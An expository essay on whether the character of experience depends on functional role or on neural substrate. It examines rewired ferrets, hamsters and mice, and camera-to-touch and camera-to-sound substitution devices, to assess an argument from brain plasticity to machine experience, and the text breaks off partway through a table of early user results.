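# Cortical Rewiring and Sensory Substitution as Tests of Whether Experience Depends on Function or on Substrate

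## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

Cortical rewiring is surgery that redirects sensory nerves to a part of the brain they do not normally reach. Sensory substitution uses a device to supply through one sense the information that another normally gathers, as when a camera drives a grid of vibrators on a blind person's back. Philosophers and neuroscientists draw on both, and on studies of the visual cortex in blind people, to find out what determines the character of an experience, such as whether it is one of seeing, hearing or touch. That character may depend on what the active brain tissue does or on which tissue is active. The question matters outside neuroscience because some people who think it depends on what the tissue does also conclude that a computer organised in the right way would have experiences of the same kind.

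### Crossed nerves

William James raised the question before the experiments were done. In *Psychology* (1892), he asked his readers to imagine splicing the outer end of the optic nerves to the ears and the outer end of the auditory nerves to the eyes. He wrote that we would then "hear the lightning and see the thunder", because he thought the place excited in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, determines what a person feels. Pressing on the retina, or pinching or electrifying the living optic nerve, makes a person see flashes of light because each ultimately excites the occipital lobes at the back of the head.

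Emil du Bois-Reymond had already imagined crossing the nerves of sight and hearing in *Ignoramos et ignorabimus* (1872), and had reached the same result. He had a surgical precedent in the work of the physiologist Vulpian, who had cut the tongue's taste and muscle nerves and got each to heal onto the other, so that excitation passed between the two sets of fibres. Du Bois-Reymond took this to show that all nerves carry the same kind of signal, and that the brain regions they lead to turn it into light or sound.

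The doctrine of specific nerve energies, which the German physiologist Johannes Müller set out in his *Handbuch der Physiologie des Menschen* (1833–40), underlies both versions. *Realism without Tears I* (Isaac 2019) reconstructs Müller's evidence as a dissociation that runs in both directions. One cause can produce many kinds of sensation, as when electricity produces a flash in the eye, a ringing in the ear and a taste on the tongue. Many causes can also produce one kind of sensation, since light, pressure and inflammation all produce flashes in the eye. A vibrating tuning fork tickles the skin but produces no sensation of sound there, so the vibration alone cannot explain what a listener hears. Müller concluded that what reaches consciousness is a condition of the sensory nerve, not a quality of the outside object. He added that no sensory nerve can do the work of another, which is the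 part of the doctrine that rewiring tests most directly.

Müller did not know whether the special quality belonged to the nerve itself or to the part of the brain that the nerve feeds. Isaac points out that the evidence Müller gave all favoured the brain, including the case of a patient who kept seeing phantom visions after losing an eye. According to Isaac, Müller hesitated because scientists had recently rejected phrenology, and with it the idea that different brain regions have different functions. That idea came back in the 1860s, when Paul Broca linked damage in the left frontal lobe to loss of speech. By 1892 James could write with some confidence about places in the cortex.

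The two versions of the doctrine make the same prediction about James's splice, because light would drive both the auditory nerve and the auditory cortex. They make different predictions about the ferret operation, in which fibres from the retina grow into an auditory centre. If the nerve fixes the character of the experience, the ferret should see, but if the cortical area fixes it, the ferret should hear.

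James was more careful than his most famous line suggests. He reported a dispute among psychologists, including Wilhelm Wundt, over whether the quality of a feeling depends on the place stimulated or on the sort of current the nerve delivers. He also allowed that the force which habitually strikes a sense organ might gradually change the organ, then the nerve fibre, then the cortical centre and the feeling that goes with it. He thought such changes were extremely slow, so he confined his claim about place to adults. O'Regan (2013), in *Rewired animals and sensory substitution*, treats the ferrets as a counterexample to James's prediction. They do count against the thought experiment as people usually tell it, but they had surgery as newborns, and James's remarks on slow modification leave open whether his claim applies to newborn brains.

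### Role, substrate and grain

The substrate of a process is the physical stuff that carries it out. The word can refer to a cortical area (auditory cortex as opposed to visual cortex), neural tissue in general, or a material such as silicon. The distinction matters because an operation that moves vision to auditory cortex changes the cortical area but leaves the rest of the substrate as it was, including the living neurons and the chemicals they use to signal.

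The functional role of a state or a brain region is what it does: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. The grain of a description is how much detail it gives about that role. At a very coarse grain, the role of the visual system might be "detects light", which the sensor on a supermarket door also does. A finer description would include a map of the visual field, cells that respond to edges at particular angles, and how these guide reaching, naming and remembering. The finest would give the behaviour of every neuron, and at that grain probably no two people have brain regions with the same role. A claim of "same role" therefore means little without a stated grain. Such a claim is easier to establish at a coarser grain, but it also rules out less.

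Functionalism is the view that a mental state's type depends on the role it plays, whatever its internal constitution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), this role consists of causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. In a simple example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire to be out of the state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states with mousetraps, which can be made of anything that does the job, and contrasts them with diamonds, which must have the right composition as well as being hard and clear. Hilary Putnam gave functionalism much of its support in 1967. According to the entry on multiple realizability in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he argued that mammals,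 reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain although they are unlikely to share a kind of brain state. Philosophers call it multiple realization when relevantly different kinds of physical process carry out the same kind of mental state. In 1972 Ned Block and Jerry Fodor added two considerations to the argument, the plasticity of neurons and the likelihood of artificial intelligence.

The main rival in what follows is the mind–brain identity theory, which holds that experiences are brain processes and do not merely accompany them (*The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). J. J. C. Smart, in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), insisted that he meant identity in the strict sense. The usual comparison is with water, which is identical to H2O. Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, notes that the theory therefore requires each type of experience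 to correspond to one type of brain state. If creatures with very different brains had experiences like ours, one type of experience would correspond to many types of brain state, and the theory would fail in that form. It still has adherents, including Polger, whose *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, written fifty years after Smart's paper, recommends more or less the claims that Smart made.

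Finding that the character of experience does not follow cortical area would refute a simple form of localisation, the one in James's thought experiment, but not the identity theory. Smart identified sensations with processes, not locations. If the kind of process that normally occurs in visual cortex comes to occur in a rewired animal's auditory cortex, an identity theorist can accept that the animal sees with its auditory cortex. Susan Hurley and Alva Noë similarly argue in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003) that even if every type of experience depends on neural properties at some location, activity at one location can have different neural properties at different times.

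### Character and presence

Experiential character is what an experience is like, for example visual rather than auditory. Presence of experience is whether there is any experience at all. Hurley and Noë make this distinction in terms of explanatory gaps, where an account of neural activity seems to leave something about experience unexplained. Their "absolute gap" is the question of why neural activity comes with any experience. Their "comparative gaps" concern character, such as why particular neural activity goes with seeing rather than hearing, or with seeing red rather than green.

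Du Bois-Reymond stated the absolute gap bluntly in 1872. He argued that a scientist who knew the position and motion of every atom in a brain as precisely as astronomers know those of the planets would still find only matter in motion. He concluded that the presence of even the simplest sensation would never be explained. He did not distinguish the presence of sensation from its character, but his argument mainly concerns its presence.

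The comparative gaps seem easier to close than the absolute one, though studying neurons more closely may not close them. Hurley and Noë imagine a microscopic visitor inside the visual system who watches neurons fire but cannot tell from the nearby activity whether there is any experience, whether it is visual, or whether it is of something red. On their reading, Müller had seen this problem and answered that activity is visual because stimulation of the retina produced it. They object that this does not explain why activity that starts in the eye should feel like seeing and activity that starts in the ear should feel like hearing. They propose to explain the difference by how a perceiver's movements change what the senses receive. They offer this explanation only for the comparative gaps and leave open whether its success would help with the absolute one.

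The evidence from living brains has the same restriction. Ferrets, blind Braille readers and wearers of substitution devices all have working brains, and hardly anyone doubts that they have experiences of some sort. The experiments vary the character of those experiences but not whether the subject has any, which is the first thing in dispute with a silicon system.

### The anatomy

Light excites cells in the retina, whose output travels along the optic nerve. The fibres that matter most for conscious vision run to the visual thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and cells there project to the primary visual cortex in the occipital lobe. When sound reaches the cochlea of the inner ear, the cochlea excites the auditory nerve. The signal passes through several stations in the brainstem and midbrain to the auditory thalamus, and cells there project to the primary auditory cortex in the upper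 part of the temporal lobe. Signals from the skin pass through another part of the thalamus to the somatosensory cortex in the parietal lobe.

These cortical areas share the plan found in most of the cortex, with six layers of cells. Input from the thalamus arrives mainly in the fourth layer. Cells above it send fibres to other cortical areas, and cells below it send fibres to deeper structures, including back to the thalamus. The areas differ in the thickness of their layers, the density of their cells, their connections and their maps. The surface of the primary visual cortex preserves the two dimensions of the visual field, while the primary auditory cortex orders its cells by sound frequency, mainly along one direction. The common plan makes it plausible that one area could take over another's function. It also limits how much swapping areas can prove, because the two areas are already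 very similar before surgery.

A critical period is a stretch of early life when input shapes the wiring of a brain area far more strongly than it does later. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye in young kittens, and afterwards few cells in the visual cortex responded to that eye. Closing an eye in an adult cat had little effect. Results from animals rewired at birth, or from people blind since birth, may therefore not apply to someone who loses their sight at forty.

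### The argument

With these terms in place, the reasoning from brain plasticity to machine experience has six steps:

- **P1.** A cortical area other than the usual one does the work.
- **P2.** The functional role is the usual one.
- **P3.** The experience has the character that normally goes with that role.
- **C1.** So the character of an experience follows functional role, not cortical area.
- **P4.** What holds across cortical areas holds across materials.
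- **C2.** So a silicon system with that functional role would have that experience.

P1 and P2 are in tension. P1 matters only if the new area differs from the usual one in some relevant way, but P2 requires the new area to do the same job, and neural tissue may only manage that by growing more like the tissue it replaces. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sceptics raise both problems for the ferret experiments, objecting that the rewired animals see much less well than normal ones and that their auditory cortex has developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. How serious these objections are depends on the grain at which the role is described. An area that performs poorly can still have the usual role if that role is described as "guides the animal towards a light", but not if it is described at a finer grain.

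Supporting P3 requires evidence about what an experience is like, and behaviour supplies it only indirectly. A ferret can respond to a light as it would to something seen, but it cannot describe what the light is like. Hurley and Noë concede this, and credit Ned Block with the concern that the experiments may show a change in the function of auditory cortex without showing a change in the quality of the animal's experience. People can describe their experiences, so the case for P3 relies heavily on the human cases, though people's reports bring difficulties of their own.

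C1 generalises from P1–P3, and the generalisation has apparent counterexamples. Some people who have lost an arm also feel a touch on the missing arm when their face is stroked, apparently because signals from the face have spread into cortex that used to serve the arm. The experience keeps the character typical of that cortex. Hurley and Noë call this cortical dominance, and the opposite outcome, in which the character changes to suit the new input, cortical deference. If both occur, C1 cannot be true without qualification. A defender of C1 must either show that the role has not really changed in cases of dominance or restrict C1 to certain conditions, such as rewiring early in life.

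The word "substrate" changes its meaning at P4. In P1 the substrate that varies is a cortical area, and in C2 it is a material. A philosopher who thinks that consciousness depends on something about living tissue can consistently accept every step through C1 and reject P4, because every case so far has involved living tissue. C1 also concerns only the character of experiences that are already present, whereas C2's claim that a silicon system "would have that experience" requires the system to have experience in the first place. P4 therefore has to justify both the move from cortical area to material and the move from the character of experience to its presence.

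### Two ways to test it

Experiments can bear on C1 by keeping the role the same, changing the cortical area or material that performs it, and checking whether the experience changes. If an animal can see with its auditory cortex, then visual cortex is not necessary for seeing. The rewired-ferret experiments follow this design, as do experiments that replace neurons with other material, but only the latter vary the substrate in the sense that C2 requires.

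The other design keeps the tissue and changes its role. If activity in the visual cortex of a blind person produces a feeling of touch, then activity in visual cortex is not sufficient for a visual experience. Studies of blind people use this design, because blindness changes the role of visual cortex. Substitution devices also use it. The vibrators press on the same skin and the signals reach the same somatosensory cortex as before, but the pattern now comes from distant objects and shifts as the wearer moves the camera.

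| Cases | What stays the same | What changes | If character follows role | If character follows tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewired ferrets | The role: guiding behaviour by light | The cortical area | The ferret sees the light | The ferret hears the light |
| Replacement of neurons | The role of the cells replaced | The material | The experience stays as it was | The experience changes or disappears |
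| Visual cortex in blind people | The cortical area | Its input and its tasks | Activity there feels like touch | Activity there looks like something |
| Camera-to-touch devices | The skin and the somatosensory cortex | What the stimulation tracks, and how it varies with movement | The experience becomes more like vision | The experience remains touch |

The table sorts the cases by their usual description, but some also fit the other description. The ferret case can be described as seeing moving to a new area or as the auditory cortex gaining a new function.

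A harder problem is that something other than role might explain a positive result. If the rewired ferret sees, the reason could be the role its auditory cortex has taken on, or it could be that the signals start in the retina, as Müller's doctrine implies on Hurley and Noë's reading. Braille reading by blind people leaves the same two explanations open, because the signals start in the fingertips and the task is tactile. The devices separate the two. Stimulation keeps arriving from the skin throughout, so a change in the sense organ that feeds the cortex cannot explain any shift towards vision. Hurley and Noë rely on the devices for this reason, so their argument depends on how good the evidence is that wearers' experience shifts.

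## Ferrets whose eyes feed the auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues published the first rewired-ferret experiment in 1988. They were studying development and wanted to know whether a region of cortex becomes visual because of its own make-up or because of the signals it receives early in life. In the philosophical argument, their results serve as evidence for P1, P2 and P3. The strength of that evidence depends on what the surgery changes and what it leaves intact.

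### The surgery

A ferret's retina normally sends fibres to the visual thalamus and to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head towards things. The auditory thalamus gets most of its input from the inferior colliculus, a midbrain structure that processes sound. The surgeon destroys the superior colliculus, where many retinal fibres would have ended, and cuts the fibres that carry sound signals up to the auditory thalamus. Retinal fibres then grow into the auditory thalamus and connect with the cells there.

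The surgery leaves the auditory cortex intact. It receives fibres from the auditory thalamus, as in any ferret, but those fibres now carry signals from the eye.

The method began with work on hamsters. According to the review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* (2012), Schneider showed that damage to the superior colliculus at birth makes retinal fibres grow into places where few or none normally go. One lesion quadrupled the retinal connections in the lateral posterior nucleus, a secondary visual relay in the thalamus. Douglas Frost, in hamsters, and Sur, in ferrets, then added the second cut, which let retinal fibres grow into the auditory thalamus.

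*Intrinsic Constraints on Cross-modal Plasticity* (Ellsworth, 2004), a later doctoral thesis from Sur's laboratory, reports that destroying the inferior colliculus alone in mice was enough to bring retinal fibres into the auditory thalamus. Destroying the superior colliculus alone increased the retinal input to the lateral posterior nucleus but brought no retinal fibres into the auditory thalamus.

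The surgeon has to operate very early. *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* (Pallas, Littman and Moore, 1999) describes surgery within 24 hours of birth. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports surgery one day after birth and explains that, at this age, the fibres from a ferret's thalamus are still waiting in a temporary layer beneath the cortex proper. The long connections that will later link cells within a cortical area have not begun to grow, so visual signals can influence the circuits of the auditory cortex while they form. Many earlier studies of visual deprivation started after such circuits were in place, so they could show whether activity maintains the circuits but not whether it helps to create them.

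In the visual thalamus, fibres from the two eyes end in separate layers. Angelucci, Clasca and colleagues (1997), in *Experimentally Induced Retinal Projections to the Ferret Auditory Thalamus*, found that the new fibres in the auditory thalamus instead end in scattered clusters that fit the layout of that region's own cells. Fibres from the two eyes still end in separate, neighbouring clusters.

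Ellsworth found a chemical cause of part of the pattern in mice. The auditory thalamus contains a gradient of ephrins, proteins that repel certain growing nerve fibres, similar to the one in the visual thalamus. Retinal fibres from the eye on the same side ended mostly where ephrin levels were low. In mice that lacked two of the ephrins, these fibres spread more widely. The host tissue therefore partly determines where the new fibres end.

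### A visual map in auditory cortex

In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1990) found that a two-dimensional map of the retina had replaced the usual one-dimensional map of sound frequency in rewired ferrets, so that neighbouring patches of cortex responded to neighbouring parts of the visual field. They attribute the map partly to the ordinary fibres from the auditory thalamus and partly to patterns of activity in the retina. Neighbouring retinal cells tend to fire together, and connections that are active together tend to strengthen, which could create order that the auditory wiring does not provide.

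*Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe et al., 1992) reports that individual cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded more poorly than cells in normal visual cortex and responded to larger areas of the visual field.

Sharma and colleagues looked for an arrangement of cells more distinctive of visual cortex. Cells there that prefer edges at the same angle sit together in patches, and patches for different angles meet at points, like the vanes of a pinwheel. The researchers showed moving stripes to four rewired ferrets and three normal ones and measured tiny changes in the light reflected from the cortical surface, which vary with the activity beneath it.

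The rewired auditory cortex had patches and pinwheels, and its preference for particular angles was as strong as that of normal visual cortex. Recordings from single cells showed the same. The 42 cells recorded in rewired auditory cortex fired at an average of 13.7 spikes per second, compared with 14.2 for the 48 cells in normal visual cortex. These responses look stronger than the poor ones found earlier. Sharma and colleagues recorded from the upper layers of cortex after imaging had located visual activity, which may explain some of the difference.

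The layout of the map matched that of visual cortex less closely. The patches were larger and less regularly spaced, with about a quarter as many pinwheel centres per unit area. To find out why, Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer that travels back along nerve fibres to the cells they come from, which showed which cells in the area connect to the injected spot. The table gives their averages.

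| Measure | Normal auditory cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for particular angles | No visual response found | As strong as in visual cortex | Strong |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | Not applicable | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Clusters of connected cells per injection | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Main direction in which the connections spread | Front to back | Side to side | Side to side |
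| Greatest extent of the connected cells | 3.2 mm | 4.0 mm | 4.8 mm |
| Regularity of the connections' spacing | Lowest | Intermediate | Highest |

In both visual cortex and rewired auditory cortex, the connections mainly linked patches that responded most strongly to similar angles. The rewired area had therefore acquired some of the internal wiring of visual cortex, although the surgeon had operated only on structures below the cortex. The samples were small, and the intermediate figure for the extent of the connections did not differ reliably from either of the others, but the differences in pinwheels and regularity are clearer.

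Whether P2 holds thus depends on how finely the role is described. A rewired cell does what a cell in visual cortex does if the role is "responds to edges at one angle and not others", but the area as a whole does not have the same role if the description includes the layout of the map or the size of the region each cell covers. According to Sharma and colleagues, the signals also come mostly from different classes of retinal output cell. Most of the rewired input comes from W cells, whereas visual cortex gets most of its input from X and Y cells.

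### What stayed auditory

The surgery left the route from the auditory thalamus to the auditory cortex intact. Ellsworth compared gene activity in the visual and auditory thalamus of mice and found that the auditory thalamus kept its distinctive profile after losing its normal input. The loss did, however, create conditions that let nearby fibres grow in.

Connections between cortical areas are a more mixed case. Pallas and colleagues found changes in the fibres that link the auditory cortex to its counterpart in the other hemisphere. Within the same hemisphere, Sharma and colleagues examined the anterior auditory field, which normally receives fibres from both the auditory thalamus and the primary auditory cortex. It too had developed patches of cells that responded most strongly to particular angles, so visual signals had reached at least one further area along the auditory system's usual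 routes.

If some auditory fibres escape the surgery, the same cortex may also go on responding to sound, though less well. Pallas's laboratory page at Georgia State University describes later work there by Yuting Mao, who found that the visual input impaired the remaining auditory function. The auditory cortex of normal ferrets also receives some visual input. The review *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009) describes inputs of this kind from other parts of the cortex. Sharma and colleagues could not detect any visual response with their imaging method in two normal ferrets, so these inputs are probably much weaker than those the surgery adds.

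These details matter to P1 because the rewired area keeps its location, its thalamic source and at least some of its outputs, but its internal connections change. *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010), a post on the blog The Bounds of Cognition, uses that change to object to Noë's claim that experience varies in these animals while the underlying neural activity does not.

### Light, sound and two reward spouts

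Recordings show what cells respond to, but not whether the animal can use the responses. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur tested this in 2000 with ferrets that had one rewired hemisphere and one normal one. Each half of the visual field projects mainly to the opposite hemisphere, so the experimenters could test either hemisphere by changing where they showed a light.

The experimenters trained the ferrets to go to one reward spout after a light and to another after a sound. During training, the lights appeared where the intact hemisphere would process them. The Mind Hacks blog post *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the test with a ferret trained to go left for lights and right for sounds. The experimenter then shows a light to the rewired side. The ferret should go right if it takes the light to be more like a sound, and left if it takes it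 to be more like a light.

When shown a light, the ferrets went to the spout assigned to lights. This alone does not show that they used auditory cortex, because the surgery had left the visual thalamus of the rewired hemisphere in place, and visual signals could have reached cortex there by the ordinary route as well as the new one. The researchers therefore destroyed the visual thalamus in that hemisphere, including the lateral posterior nucleus, and tested the animals again before destroying the rewired auditory cortex.

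*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reproduces the results from one ferret. Before either lesion, the ferret scored highly with both sounds and lights. Destroying the visual thalamus made no significant difference. Destroying the auditory cortex left its responses to sound largely intact but greatly reduced its responses to light on that side.

The order of the lesions makes this strong evidence for P1. The ferret still responded to light after losing its visual thalamus, so it did not need the ordinary route. It mostly failed to respond after losing its auditory cortex as well, which rules out stray light reaching the intact hemisphere or a surviving midbrain pathway as the explanation for its earlier responses. It still responded to sound, so the second lesion had not simply left it unable to perform the task. The intact hemisphere could presumably still handle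 sound, since each hemisphere receives signals from both ears.

The researchers also tested how much detail the new pathway could convey by showing the ferrets patterns of parallel stripes, called gratings, with different spacings. The ferrets could tell the spacings apart using the rewired pathway, but its acuity was lower than that of the normal one. This is consistent with the rewired cells responding to larger areas of the visual field and receiving input from a different class of retinal cell.

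The acuity test matters for P2 because a sensor that registered only the presence of light could not distinguish stripes of different widths. However, neither test shows that the ferrets used their cells' preference for particular angles. Makin and Krakauer also argue that detecting a light requires only a generic computation that auditory cortex could already perform.

Sur told Reuters that if someone lost their visual cortex, other areas could take over its function "in principle, but not in practice" (reprinted in Bioprocess Online, 2000).

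### Hamsters that tell patterns apart

In the same year, Frost and colleagues tested rewired hamsters on visual discrimination. The surgery produced two unusual routes, one through the auditory thalamus and another through visual parts of the thalamus that normally receive little direct input from the retina. The hamsters lacked the normal route from the retina through the main visual thalamus to primary visual cortex, yet both new routes could support visually guided behaviour.

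The hamster result supports P2 in a second species and with a different task. It also shows that the auditory route is not special, since retinal signals diverted to a secondary visual relay could serve as well. The hamsters' success shows that they could use the information, but because they did not have to sort lights from sounds, it adds little about whether the information seemed visual to them.

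### Mice that learn to fear a light

An experiment on mice shows that the usual causes of a state can be separated from its usual effects. Normal mice learn to fear a sound much faster than they learn to fear a light. Newton, Ellsworth and colleagues (2004), in *Acceleration of visually cued conditioned fear through the auditory pathway*, suggest that wiring explains the difference. The auditory thalamus sends fibres directly to the lateral amygdala, which is central to learned fear, while the visual thalamus reaches it mainly by indirect routes. If that is right, light signals that pass through the auditory thalamus should be able to produce fear as quickly as sounds do.

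Ellsworth's thesis describes the design. The researchers destroyed the inferior colliculus on both sides in ten newborn mice, and put ten others through the same procedure without making the lesion. When the mice were adults, the researchers paired a cue with a mild electric shock to the feet three times. The cue was a 75-decibel noise for some mice and a set of flickering lights for others. It lasted five seconds, and the shock came during the last two. Two days later the researchers put each mouse in a different chamber, scented with vanilla, and presented the cue for three minutes without a shock. A camera recorded how long the mouse froze, a standard sign of fear in rodents.

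After one session, the unlesioned mice froze in response to the sound but not the light. The rewired mice froze in response to either. By the end of three sessions, all the groups had learned, so the rewiring had changed only how quickly the mice learned.

Newton and colleagues also looked at Fos, a gene that becomes active in neurons after certain kinds of stimulation. They report that light switched it on in the auditory thalamus and lateral amygdala of rewired mice, much as sound did in normal ones. A further control ruled out the simpler explanation that any extra visual input to the amygdala would speed up learning. Five mice with lesions of the superior colliculus had extra retinal fibres in the lateral posterior nucleus, which also projects to the amygdala, but they learned no faster than unlesioned mice.

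MIT News reported that the mice had learned to respond to the light "as if they had heard it instead of seen it", but this goes beyond the evidence. The rewired mice still had a working visual pathway, and light produced levels of Fos in their visual thalamus and visual cortex similar to those in unlesioned mice. Both groups also froze less during the first thirty seconds of light in the test, which Ellsworth interprets as a reaction to an unfamiliar light. The rewired mice may well have seen the light in the ordinary way while a second set of signals reached the amygdala by a more direct route. In the same MIT News story, Sur makes the more modest claim that visual inputs can use the auditory route to produce a learned behaviour.

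Ellsworth sees an apparent conflict between the mouse and ferret results. In the ferrets, visual input appeared to change what the auditory pathway did, whereas in the mice the auditory thalamus kept its usual outputs and the light came to have an effect that normally only sounds have. She suggests that new input can shape a pathway's later connections only if it arrives while they are forming and there is some pressure on them to change.

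The ferret and mouse results conflict less than they seem to, because the animals had different tasks. The ferrets had to group a light with other lights or with sounds, while the mice only had to learn that a light predicted a shock. A mouse could classify the light as a light and still learn to fear it unusually fast.

The mice nevertheless make P2 harder to establish. Visual signals routed through their auditory thalamus have the usual cause, light, but affect the speed of fear learning as sound usually does. If a state's functional role includes everything it causes, these signals do not have the ordinary role of visual signals. A defender of P2 can say that the speed of fear learning is too minor to matter, but would then need a principled way to decide which effects belong to the role. The same question arises for the rewired ferrets, whose auditory cortex passes visual signals to other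 auditory areas.

### What the choice of spout shows about experience

Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur wrote that the ferrets responded as though they perceived the lights as visual rather than auditory. They concluded that the input to a cortical area largely determines which sense that area serves. Pallas's page at Georgia State University makes the stronger claim that the ferrets "could perceive light using their auditory cortex". If perceiving light means detecting it and using it to guide behaviour, the lesion results support this claim well. P3 also requires that the experience have the character of seeing.

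The choice of spout does count against one alternative. Suppose that activity in auditory cortex always produces an experience of sound, and that a ferret chooses a spout by how the stimulus seems to it. A light on the rewired side should then send the ferret to the spout for sounds. It does not, so at least one of these suppositions must be false. The researchers in effect reject the first.

Ned Block suggests that the function may have changed while the quality of the experience stayed the same. If so, the ferret would have sound-like experiences that it had learned to treat as information about lights. It would go to the correct spout because of the information those experiences carried, not because of what they were like.

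The ferrets had plenty of opportunity to learn this, because the researchers operated on them at birth and tested them as adults. As a ferret grew, objects would often have moved across its visual field from the side its intact hemisphere handles to the side its rewired hemisphere handles. Closing its eyes would have stopped the signals on both sides, and turning its head would have changed them in similar ways. Hurley and Noë think that such regularities help to make an experience visual. If Block's suggestion is right, these regularities could equally teach an animal to use an experience that is not visual.

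The order of the tests also makes the results harder to interpret. The ferret whose results Makin and Krakauer reproduce was first tested with lights on its rewired side while its visual thalamus was still intact. It may have relied on ordinary vision then and carried an established habit into the later tests, when only the auditory route remained. The later result still shows that auditory cortex could sustain the response, but it is weaker evidence that signals there seemed to the animal like ordinary seeing from the start.

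But Block's suggestion requires the sound-like quality to make no difference to a choice between lights and sounds, where we might expect it to matter most. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why the quality should stay auditory when the animal's use of the signals, its ability to tell them apart and much of the wiring within the area have all changed. The rewired cortex is no longer normal auditory cortex, so it isn't enough to point out that auditory cortex normally produces auditory experience.

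One can also accept the behaviour without drawing any conclusion about the quality of the experience. The ferret had two spouts, so it could only class the stimulus with lights or with sounds. An experience unlike either would still have more in common with the lights if it came from a definite place in front of the animal and vanished when the animal shut its eyes. Going to the light spout would therefore show how the ferret grouped the stimulus, not that the experience was the same on both sides. This position is more cautious than Block's because it does not claim that the experience is auditory, and the experiment gives no reason to reject it.

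The test does not even establish that the light produced a conscious experience. Ellsworth mentions blindsight, in which people with damage to primary visual cortex respond to things they have difficulty recognising. These people often say they do not see those things. The ferrets are no doubt conscious, but a conscious animal can respond to a signal without being conscious of it. A ferret whose visual thalamus had been destroyed might have used its auditory cortex to respond to light without being conscious of the light.

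Better behavioural tests could narrow the possibilities. A third spout that gave a reward when neither a light nor a sound had occurred would let the ferret show that a stimulus on the rewired side was unlike both or had gone unnoticed. Experimenters could also have the ferret match the brightness of lights on the two sides, or check whether the same visual illusions affected it on both. If it passed these tests, its rewired responses would resemble ordinary vision in more respects, and a hidden difference in quality would be less plausible. Someone who shared Block's doubt could still say that the animal had learned these equivalences too. Ellsworth, who worked on rewired animals in the laboratory that created them, concludes that the experiments cannot determine whether a ferret perceives activity in its auditory cortex as light or as sound.

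## Devices that turn camera images into touch or sound

A rewired ferret can only show what it perceives by choosing a spout, but a person using a sensory substitution device can describe what the stimulation is like. How much we can learn from the description depends on when the person became blind, because someone who went blind at thirty may fill in a picture from visual memories that someone blind from birth doesn't have.

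### A picture on the back or the tongue

Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues introduced their device in the *Nature* paper *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969). The user sat in a dental chair whose back held 400 vibrators in a 20-by-20 grid about 25 centimetres across, and turned two wheels to aim a television camera on a tripod. Each vibrator corresponded to one small region of the camera's picture and shook at 60 cycles per second whenever that region was bright. The grid could not convey shades of grey, so a white cup against a dark cloth became a cup-shaped patch of vibration. Loomis, Klatzky and Giudice (2016) give this work as the best example of general-purpose substitution, as opposed to devices built for a particular task.

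Later versions delivered the picture to the abdomen, the thigh or a fingertip. *Seeing with the Brain* (Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek, 2003) describes one for the tongue, with 144 gold-plated electrodes in a 12-by-12 grid on a thin plastic strip. The tongue's receptors lie close to the surface and saliva conducts electricity well, so the tongue needs only about 3 per cent of the voltage a fingertip needs. Each active electrode delivers 50 bursts a second, each made up of three very short pulses, and the display can convey shades of grey. The back and sides of the tongue are less sensitive than the front and middle, so software lets users adjust the strength of the stimulation for each region.

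### A picture in sound

The vOICe, which the Dutch engineer Peter Meijer described in 1992, converts images into sound. It sweeps across each image from left to right, taking about a second, and plays each column of the image as a chord. A pixel's height sets the pitch of its tone, and its brightness sets the loudness. While the sweep is in column *j*, the sound is

*s*(*t*) = Σᵢ *b*ᵢⱼ sin(2π*f*ᵢ*t*),

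where *b*ᵢⱼ is the brightness of the pixel in row *i* of that column and *f*ᵢ is the frequency assigned to row *i*.

A four-by-four grid is enough to show a chair from the side, with its back on the left and a grey seat. In the table, 1 is full brightness and 0 is black. The frequencies are chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Row | Tone | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
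| Top | 4,000 Hz | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2,000 Hz | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 1,000 Hz | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Bottom | 500 Hz | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a one-second sweep, each column lasts a quarter of a second. The listener first hears all four tones at full loudness, which represent the back of the chair and the rear leg. For the next half-second, the listener hears only the 1,000 Hz tone at half strength, *s*(*t*) = ½ sin(2π · 1,000*t*), which represents the seat. In the last quarter-second, the 1,000 Hz and 500 Hz tones play at full loudness, representing the front edge of the seat and the front leg.

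None of this sounds like a chair to a beginner, but anyone who measured the pitch, loudness and timing could redraw the grid exactly. The sound also changes in a regular way as the user moves. If the camera tilts down by one row, the chair moves up in the picture, so the top of its back drops out and every remaining tone rises by an octave. If the camera turns left by one column, the chair starts a quarter of a second later and the front leg disappears. Such regular relationships between a perceiver's movements and sensory input are called sensorimotor contingencies.

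The real device has a far finer grid, with up to 25,344 pixels in principle. It differs from an eye mainly in speed, since a camera movement can take up to a second to affect the sound.

### What users learned to do

In 1970, White, Saunders and colleagues reported the first year of work with the chair in *Seeing with the skin*. They had tested 25 people blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later in childhood and more than 50 sighted people. Eight of the blind participants had spent over 40 hours in the chair.

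| Task | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, square or triangle | Camera fixed, no correction of errors | Near chance after 60 trials |
| Circle, square or triangle | Errors corrected | 60% correct after 54 trials, in about 6 seconds |
| Circle, square or triangle | Errors corrected, user moves the camera | 100% correct in the third block of 18 trials, in 1 second or less |
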